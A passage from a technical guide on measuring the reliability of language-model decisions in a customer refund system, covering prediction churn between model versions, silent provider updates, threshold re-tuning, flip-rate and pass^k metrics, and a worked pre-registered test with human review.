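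*Prediction churn* is the share of cases on which two versions give different answers, whether or not either is right. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues formulated this measure in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). They show that when accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, if the new version keeps every correct answer, or as high as 19%, if the two versions never make a mistake on the same case.

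Suppose the developer of the refund system tests two versions on 1,000 labelled messages. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The negative flip rate is 3%. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, 72 of the 900 messages that the old version got right (8%) would be negative flips. Yan and colleagues divide the actual rate by the expected rate, which here gives 30 / 72 = 0.42. The two versions evidently tend to get the same messages right, but 30 customers who used to get the right response now get a wrong one.

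Churn is at least 8%, and higher if the versions gave different wrong answers to some of the 50 messages that both got wrong. Such changes can lose the company money. For example, if the right option is "send to technical support" and the wrong answer changes from "no action" to "refund", the company now pays a refund in response to a message it used to ignore. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls such changes benign, which is true if only accuracy matters.

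### Testing only the changed cases

The 870 messages that both versions got right and the 50 that both got wrong say nothing about which version is more accurate. A paired test, known to statisticians as McNemar's test, therefore uses only the other 80. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these messages would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30, in either direction, is

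p = 2 × P(at least 50 heads in 80 tosses) ≈ 0.03

so the improvement is probably real. Treating the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 messages would give a p-value of about 0.12, and the developer might wrongly dismiss the new version. The amount of churn matters too. With 100 gains and 80 losses, accuracy would also rise from 90% to 92%, but the paired test would give about 0.16.

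Cormier and colleagues use the test to save labelling work. They run both versions on a very large set of unlabelled cases and have people label only the cases where the versions disagree. This also helps when a change affects few cases. If a change alters 0.1% of answers, a fixed test set of 10,000 cases contains only about ten altered answers, and at least nine of them must be improvements to show that the new version is better.

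The test has two weaknesses when a system acts on the classifications. First, some flips are ordinary variation between identical requests, which favours neither version but inflates the negative flip rate. Repeating the old version's run shows by how much. Second, the test counts every flip equally. With the costs used earlier, 80 for a wrongful refund and 20 for a wrongly withheld one, the new version could be more accurate but more expensive. For example, adding 30 wrongful refunds would cost 2,400, while correcting 50 wrongly withheld ones would save only 1,000.

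### A change of ranking or a change of scale

A new model version, like a new wording, can shift the probabilities without changing how the model ranks the messages. The old threshold then triggers more or fewer actions. In this invented example, the old and new versions classify the same 1,000 messages.

| Version and threshold | Payments | Actions that differ from the old version's |
|---|---|---|
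| Old, 0.80 | 370 | – |
| New, 0.80 | 300 | 78 |
| New, 0.74 | 370 | 12 |

At the old threshold, switching to the new version changes 78 actions. To look for the cause without labels, we can lower the threshold until the new version makes as many payments as the old one. Only 12 changes then remain, so most of the 78 came from a change in the scale of the scores. If 70 had remained, the ranking would have changed too.

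The threshold of 0.74 may still be wrong, because the old version may have been overconfident and paid too many claims. If the new version is calibrated, the costs still imply a threshold of 0.80, and the 70 fewer payments are a correction. Choosing between the two thresholds requires labelled messages.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured such changes of scale in hosted models that graded essays. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows how the average score and the correlation with human scores changed between the two versions in each of five pairs.

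| Change of version | Average score | Correlation, old | Correlation, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than its predecessor, but a school that compared only the correlations would have missed the drop. With a fixed pass mark, many more students would have failed. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version's scores using 100 essays that people had also graded, the apparent drop disappeared on average, though a single adjustment was typically off by about 7 points. The adjustment can't correct disagreements about individual essays. Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models, wrongly failed 56% of all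 essays at a pass mark of 600. After an adjustment, it still wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

The shift can be larger when the new model estimates something different. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares six models, none of them language models, that decide when a student may move on to the next skill. One estimates the probability that the student has mastered the skill, and most of the others estimate the probability that the student's next answer will be correct. At a threshold of 0.80, the first model let students advance in 88.9% of cases on school mathematics data, and one of the others did so in 11.3%. On data from a university database course, the same two models let students advance in 66.7% and 100% of cases, so a developer could not have converted one model's threshold into the other's with a fixed formula.

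### Inherited and re-tuned thresholds

When developers change the model version, they can keep the threshold they set for the old version (an *inherited threshold*) or set it again for the new one (a *re-tuned threshold*). *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a simulated hazard task, in which a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it must not touch. A small language model reads a description of the scene and estimates the probability of a hazard, such as hitting the object or dropping the cube. The robot acts only if that probability is at or below a threshold.

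The original model's estimates were accurate, and the researchers chose a threshold of 0.23 for it. They then trained the model further on comparisons, in which a judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. An outcome that never occurs can still win such a comparison by being close. The training therefore moved 39% to 43% of the probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation described. Many of these were hazards, so the estimated danger rose.

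The next table gives the results for two training runs. Utility is the average value of a decision, counting a successful push as 100 points and a hazard as −300.

| Model | Utility, inherited threshold (0.23) | Re-tuned threshold | Utility, re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 0.23 | 13.2 |
| After training, run 1 | 10.3 | 0.46 | 13.4 |
| After training, run 2 | 10.3 | 0.42 | 13.1 |

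With the inherited threshold, the robot wrongly refused to push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Re-tuning the threshold reversed this increase, which means the model still ranked the situations by danger about as well as before. But re-tuning required the true outcomes, which developers use comparisons to avoid collecting, and it didn't correct the model's probabilities. When the model had to choose among several pushes, which involves no threshold, it did worse than a model trained on the same comparisons by a better method.

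The study covers one small model, one simulated task and a form of extra training that may not resemble a provider's update. When the researchers removed physically impossible outcomes, the average loss from the inherited threshold fell below one point. Inheriting a threshold can therefore be harmful or almost harmless, and the developer needs labelled cases to tell which.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

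In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first edition of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many readers concluded that the model had become much less capable.

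*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. It also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test had only one right answer, this change in the default guess looked like a loss of ability. A developer would make the same mistake by testing a new version only on messages for which a refund is due.

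Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called almost 99% of the numbers composite. The March version did better on this test than the critics' results suggest, perhaps because the critics had excluded composite numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

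The critics also objected that the study marked correct code as a failure if the model had wrapped it in extra text. That is a poor measure of programming ability, but the extra text would have broken software that runs the model's output directly. A developer therefore needs to know about such a change even if the model is as capable as before.

Chen and colleagues also measured churn, which is how often the two versions' final answers differed. When GPT-4 was asked to count numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of its answers changed between versions. Part of any such figure is ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) says the study found that repeated answers from the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

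### Dated versions, moving aliases and silent changes

The 2023 study compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately. Providers still typically offer *dated versions*, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which are supposed to stay the same, and *moving aliases*, which are general names that the provider can point at a newer model without the developer changing anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a test of ChatGPT-5 through a moving alias, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months.

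A dated version is safer, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that users have no practical way to verify that it stays the same. They developed a cheap check in which a program sends the letter "x" every hour, asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The program averages each token's log-probabilities over two periods and calculates the difference between the averages. It then shuffles the replies between the periods many times, recalculating the difference each time, to see whether chance could explain the original result.

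Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers in this way for more than four months, and found 36 likely changes at six of those providers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. The check works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the services they could reach returned them. The check also can't distinguish a new model from new server software, or show whether any decision changed.

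Other evidence of silent changes is weaker. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), the researchers ran the same experiment on the dated GPT-4o version eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. Their main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment could also produce zero in every run.

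Faults at the provider can have the same effect as an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests, although the interface developers used had not changed.

Providers also retire dated versions. In 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the 2026 study, after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. A developer should find out how much notice the provider gives before retiring a version, and start testing the replacement well before the retirement date.

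### A procedure for changing versions

The developer should first *pin* the version by requesting a dated version by its full name instead of an alias. The developer should store that name with every decision, along with the exact request and the probabilities. Because the provider can still change something, the software should also resend a fixed set of messages on a schedule and compare the new probabilities with the stored ones. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays. For the refund system, the set should include many messages with probabilities near 0.8.

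When a new version comes out, the developer *replays* stored cases by sending it the old requests word for word. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the cases by the kind of harm an error would cause and setting a separate limit for each group, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. The refund system might allow no unreadable answers, and fewer new errors on large refunds than on small ones. In a small trial of their method with Claude models, database code remained stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict output format often failed.

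*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, advises testing each update on recent cases as well as on a permanent set. It measures the share of requests whose outcome changes, for example from acting to escalating, and treats those requests as cases to inspect rather than failures. The developer also has to repeat the tests for order, names and added text, because the old version's results don't apply to the new one.

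Next, both versions run side by side on live messages. The old version's answers still trigger the payments, while the software only records what the new version would have done. If the two differ on 8% of actions, people label about 80 of every 1,000 messages, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer. This test can't measure how customers would respond to the new version's decisions, which matters if a conversation continues for several steps.

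The developer then resets the threshold, which requires a labelled sample drawn from all messages and scored by the new version. The 80 changed messages are enough to compare the versions but not to choose a threshold, because they leave out every case on which both versions made the same mistake. If the old version will be withdrawn before a sample can be labelled, the developer can temporarily pay refunds only when the probability is very high and send the other requests to staff.

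Finally, the developer needs a way to return to the old version if the new one causes problems. The version name, the prompt, the list of options and the threshold should change together, because using the old version with the new threshold would create a combination that nobody has tested. It is also safer to let the new version handle a small share of messages at first, since switching back doesn't recover refunds that the software has already paid. Once the provider retires the old version, the developer needs a different fallback, such as another model that they have already tested or a queue for staff.

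## Reliability metrics and the rule for letting the model act

The developer of the refund system now has results for repeated runs and for changes in order, wording, option list, added text and model version. The developer must use these results to decide whether the software may pay a refund without a person's approval.

### The two measures to put first

The *wrongful-action rate* is the share of the software's actions that it should not have taken. If the software pays 140 refunds and two go to customers who were owed nothing, the rate is 1.4%. The developer should divide by the number of refunds paid rather than by all 400 messages in the test. Dividing by all messages gives 0.5%, and that figure would fall if more customers wrote about crashing apps, even if the software paid refunds no more accurately.

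The other measure is the flip rate of the action, here the share of messages for which the software pays under one presentation and not under another. The developer should set a limit on the full flip rate, not only on how far it exceeds the flip rate for identical repeats. That excess helps the developer find the cause, but a customer who loses a refund has the same complaint whether the cause was chance or the order of a list.

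Software that never pays a refund scores zero on both measures, so the developer also needs a limit on the share of due refunds it withholds.

### What other metrics leave out

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers in one presentation | Gains and losses that cancel out; the cost of each error |
| Average flip rate | Share of compared pairs that differ | Whether a few messages flip often or many flip once |
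| Order stability S | Agreement across orders, corrected for chance | Whether the answers are right; shifts across the threshold |
| Worst-case accuracy | Share of cases right in every variant | How often each failed case goes wrong |
| pass^k | Chance that k attempts at a case all succeed | Whether a failure is a wrongful payment or a delay |
| Error against coverage | Error rate among the cases the software decides | What an irrelevant change would do to those cases |

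**Order stability.** Two random guesses agree half the time on a yes/no question but only 5% of the time on a list of 20 options, so raw agreement rates are hard to compare. *SO-Arena* corrects for this:

S = (A − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A is the share of 12 reorderings in which the model keeps the answer it gave in the original order. pₑ is the agreement expected from random picks, calculated as the average of 1/K over all items, where K is the number of options an item has. With four options and A = 0.95, S is (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.93. With two options and the same A, S is 0.90.

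Of the 18 models that *SO-Arena* tested, 14 had an S above 0.8. Laya scored 0.35, and SII-4B, Kev-4B and OpenAI's Decisions API scored between 0.68 and 0.72. On a list of four options, an S of 0.70 means about 22% of reorderings change the answer. S also reflects ordinary variation between identical requests, which *SO-Arena* does not subtract.

**Worst-case accuracy.** In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) point out that an average accuracy of 50% can mean the model is always right on half the questions or right half the time on every question. They therefore propose reporting worst-case accuracy. The table applies this metric to two invented models, each tested in eight presentations.

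| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Always the same 10% of messages | Any message, 10% of the time |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right in all eight presentations | 90% | 43% |
| Right by majority vote | 90% | Over 99% |

Of two equally accurate models, the worst-case figure favours the one that repeats its mistakes, while voting favours the one whose mistakes vary between calls. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) argues that the model that repeats its mistakes is preferable. That is reasonable if the software calls the model once, since a developer can find repeated mistakes and write a rule for them. If the software can call the model several times, independent mistakes are easier to remove by voting than repeated ones. But real mistakes are rarely independent, which is why voting helped Jev so little in the reordering tests.

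Goliakova and colleagues tested ten small open models on every possible order of up to five options to see whether a few orders are enough to estimate the flip rate across all of them. Testing as many orders as there are options predicted the full flip rate well, while testing two random orders did much worse.

**pass^k.** If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a case, the chance that k attempts drawn from those n all succeed is

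pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester averages this over all cases. A message that the model handles correctly in seven of eight calls scores 0.875 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 2, 0.50 for k = 4 and zero for k = 8.

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) shows how much the two can differ. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of a set of desktop-computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. A developer who lets the software retry until it pays a refund is relying on pass@k, which rises with every retry even if the refunds are wrong.

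Removing randomness through deterministic decoding did not make such agents reliable. It lowered pass^3 from 22.2% to 16.6% for one open model and raised it from 12.5% to 18.0% for another. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Rewriting the tasks to state what counted as success raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. This is a reason to improve vague definitions in the refund system before buying a better model.

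**Error against coverage.** *Coverage* is the share of cases that the software decides without a person. Raising the threshold for automatic decisions usually lowers both coverage and the error rate, so developers plot one against the other. Suppose model A decides 40% of messages and gets 1% of those wrong, while model B decides 70% and gets 3% wrong. To compare them fairly, the developer also needs B's error rate at 40% coverage. The curve describes only one presentation, and reordering the list could change which messages are among the 40%.

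### Why average and cumulative results seem to disagree

*SO-Arena* reports that most models keep their answer when the order of the options changes, and gives Jev 1.14 an S between 0.83 and 0.94. Song and colleagues found that the same model lost 27.8% of the questions it had initially answered correctly over eight orders. The two tests use different questions, but the counting method also matters, because *SO-Arena* averages over reorderings while Song and colleagues count a question as lost after a single error.

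The arithmetic is the same as for repeated calls. If each new order has an independent 5% chance of changing a message's decision, the average flip rate is 5%, but the decision changes at least once in seven new orders for 30% of messages.

In practice, flips cluster, so the cumulative figure is smaller than this calculation suggests. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 of its 860 correct answers, or 13.1%. If every new order had independently carried that risk, the model would have lost about 63% of those answers across seven new orders, more than twice what it actually lost. Much of the instability must therefore come from questions that the model gets wrong repeatedly.

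A developer can look for such clusters by counting how many messages flipped once, twice and so on. A small group that flips constantly is a good candidate for human review, because sending it to staff removes most of the instability and adds little to their workload.

On the 1,700 questions, Jev 1.14 was right 50.6% of the time in the original order. It was right in all eight identical requests on about 46% of the questions (its pass^8) and right in all eight orders on 36.5% (its worst-case accuracy).

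### Twelve metrics for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and measures each separately from accuracy. The approach comes from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, and similar cost across repeated runs |
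| Robustness | Accuracy kept under technical faults, changes to tools and data formats, and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, separation of successes from failures by confidence, and the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from one) |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of the violations that occur |

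If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five.

Each robustness metric is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. Like plain accuracy, it misses changes when newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Jev 1.14 would get a perfect score on Song and colleagues' reversal test, although almost a quarter of its answers changed. The refund developer should count changed actions instead.

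Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They leave safety out and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because an average can make an agent look good when it is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the rest. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because it is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation, with a quarter of the weight, in 4%. The refund developer should therefore look at the wrongful payments themselves as well as their rate.

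The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They ran each task five times unchanged and in five paraphrases, and also injected faults into 20% of operations.

Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents that could complete a task often failed on some attempts, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled technical faults well but differed widely in how they handled paraphrases. Calibration improved in recent models. Their confidence also separated successes from failures better than before in customer service, but not in the general tasks.

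Recent models broke far fewer rules. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so it can be risky to let a model calculate the amount of a payment as well as identify whether the customer asked for one.

The study tested one agent program on each of two sets of tasks and used a language model to judge violations, and all three companies have since released newer models. Still, its advice to require more reliability as human supervision decreases does not depend on those results. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

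### Minimum results set before the test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document that lists what a deployed agent may do and the evidence for allowing it. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. He and two of his five co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The paper is a working draft, so the scheme is not yet proven in use.

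A profile is a limited claim that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The tester sets minimum results, called *floors*, before running any tests. A missed safety floor blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high. The profile reports each metric separately, with no composite score.

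Fixing the limits in advance prevents the developer from seeing a flip rate of 9% and then setting the limit at 10%. Avoiding a composite score prevents a good result from offsetting a bad one. If the refund system scored 0.99 for readable answers, 0.98 for accuracy and 0.82 for stable payments, the average of 0.93 would hide the low score for payments.

The draft also grades twelve classes of action by how easily someone can undo them. Recommending or routing a case is fully reversible, placing a hold on an account is partly reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. The refund system therefore needs different limits for its different options. A flip rate that is acceptable for "send to billing" would be far too high for "refund".

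Automation can also turn a reversible step into an irreversible one. Hsu and colleagues note that several agents together can take an action that none of them could take alone. If the billing team's software automatically pays whatever arrives in its queue, sending a message to billing in effect makes a payment, and the developer has to test that step as a payment.

### How many cases a test needs

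The calculation used earlier for matching answers also applies to payments. If none of n independent payments is wrong, the highest true rate q that the result leaves plausible is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 140 payments, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.1%. With two errors, the upper limit is 4.4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 payments without an error, or about 850 labelled messages if the software pays on 35% of them. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 payments without an error.

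In these formulas, n is the number of different cases, not the number of calls. Sending 400 messages 28 times each produces 11,200 answers but only 400 independent tests of whether the model understands customers. If ρ is the correlation between errors on the same message, the calls are worth approximately

effective cases = 400 × 28 / (1 + 27ρ)

The effective sample size is 400 if errors on the same message always occur together (ρ = 1), and 443 if ρ = 0.9. Dividing 3 by 11,200 would put the wrongful-action rate below 0.03%, but the test cannot support that claim because results for the same message are not independent. Two messages from the same customer about the same charge are not independent either.

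The repeated calls are still useful for measuring flips, provided the developer calculates the uncertainty by message rather than by call. One way to do this is the *bootstrap*, in which a program draws 400 messages at random from the 400 in the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the flip rate, keeping all 28 calls for each message together. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the flip rate. Drawing individual calls instead of whole messages could make that range about five times too narrow. Song and colleagues used the bootstrap and also kept related questions together.

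### A full test of the refund system

The developer takes a random sample of 400 recent messages. Two people label each one without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. A refund is due for 160 of the messages. The software sends 28 requests for every message.

| Test | Requests per message | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 8 | Nothing |
| Orders | 8 | The options follow two Latin squares, so each option holds each position twice |
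| Wordings | 6 | The question appears in six checked paraphrases |
| Option lists | 4 | One list uses letters as labels, one adds an unrelated option, one adds "goodwill credit", and one splits "send to billing" in two |
| Distractor texts | 2 | One adds a sentence about a sister's refund, the other a neutral sentence of the same length |

That makes 400 × 28 = 11,200 calls. The calls are cheap, and most of the work is labelling the messages and checking that each variant leaves the right action unchanged. If "goodwill credit" is the right option for a message, that message needs a different list of options.

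Before the first call, the developer writes down the limits:

- Wrongful payments must be below 5% of payments.
- Wrongly withheld refunds must be below 20% of refunds due.
- The payment decision must flip for fewer than 6% of messages in each test.

A test passes only if the upper end of its 95% range is below the limit. If the model fails the option-list test, approval covers only the current list, while failing any other test blocks automatic payment. The limits are a judgement about what the company and its customers can accept.

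The results below are invented. In the first of the eight repeats, the software pays 140 refunds, two of them wrongly, and withholds 22 of the 160 that are due.

| Measure | Result | Upper 95% limit | Acceptance limit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments | 1.4% | 4.4% | 5% | Yes |
| Refunds wrongly withheld | 13.8% | 19% | 20% | Yes |
| Flips, repeats | 2.5% | 4.2% | 6% | Yes |
| Flips, orders | 9.5% | 12.3% | 6% | No |
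| Flips, wordings | 3.5% | 5.4% | 6% | Yes |
| Flips, option lists | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6% | No |
| Flips, distractor texts | 2.3% | 3.9% | 6% | Yes |

The software is not allowed to pay refunds based on a single model call, because for 38 of the 400 messages, the payment depended on the order of the list or on chance. A developer who looked only at wrongful payments would have approved it. When each message was sent eight times in identical requests, the decision changed for ten messages, so reordering the list accounts for the other 7 percentage points. A better server or a lower temperature would not fix this sensitivity to order.

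The developer can use the saved results to try another rule without calling the model again. Under this rule, the software pays if "refund" reaches 0.8 in all four orders of the first Latin square, refuses if it reaches 0.8 in none, and otherwise passes the message to staff.

| Outcome in four orders | Messages | Refund due |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 122 | 121 |
| Send to staff | 30 | 24 |
| Do not pay | 248 | 15 |

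There is now one wrongful payment, and the software withholds 15 due refunds instead of 22. Applying the same rule to the second Latin square moves 17 messages between an automatic outcome and a person, but none between payment and refusal. With no such reversals in 400 messages, their true rate is probably below 0.75%.

The new rule is promising, but the developer chose it after seeing these 400 messages, so it may work better on them than on future messages. It needs to be tested on a fresh sample against the same limits. Until it passes, the software can prepare refunds for staff to approve. If it passes, the rule is approved only for this model version, list of options and threshold, and changing any of them requires a new test.

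### What to do after a failed test

| Response | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|
| Take a vote over several presentations | Errors that most presentations share |
| Act only when all presentations agree | Errors that all presentations share |
| Send a middle band of probabilities to a person | Confident errors outside the band; careless review |
| Allow only reversible actions | Errors that nobody notices in time |
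| Refuse to let the model act | The cost, delay and inconsistency of human decisions |

A majority vote is the mildest response, since the software still decides every case. It works best on an erratic model like the one in the hypothetical comparison, but it can let a 5–3 split trigger an automatic payment. For an action as hard to reverse as a refund, requiring a unanimous vote is safer.

Agreement among identical requests is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Song and colleagues found that when Jev gave the same answer to all eight identical requests, it was right only 53.7% to 55.1% of the time, hardly better than its accuracy on all the questions. A developer who requires unanimity should therefore vary how the question is presented instead of repeating the same request. Even then, the developer should use labelled cases to measure how often the unanimous answers are wrong.

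A review band uses two thresholds. The refund software might pay at 0.94 or above, refuse at 0.25 or below, and send everything in between to staff. These thresholds follow from the costs in the earlier example, where review cost 5 per message. The band catches cases close to a threshold, but it misses a message that the model misclassifies with a score of 0.97.

Roitman warns that replacing the person with a stronger model fails when both models make the same mistakes, and cites a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which models judged answers against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, about 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Combining Jev with a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the better of the two, even with the best possible thresholds. Before adding a second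 model, the developer should check how often it is right on cases the first one gets wrong.

Hsu and colleagues warn that human reviewers who supervise a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to approve whatever it proposes. They suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, blocked from taking effect, to see whether anyone notices. If staff approve 50 prepared refunds in two minutes, the software is in practice paying them on its own and should have to meet the stricter limits.

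Limiting the software to reversible actions reduces the harm from errors but doesn't make them less frequent. For example, the software could schedule a refund for the next day so that staff can cancel it before then. This protects the company only if someone checks the scheduled refunds. It doesn't help a customer whose refund the software wrongly withholds, so the customer needs an easy way to ask for a person.

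If the model fails on wrongful payments and no combination of presentations brings the rate down, the developer should not let it act. The messages then go back to staff, who also make mistakes and change their minds. The developer can give staff some of the same 400 messages twice, a few weeks apart, and compare their wrongful payments and flips with the limits the model failed to meet.
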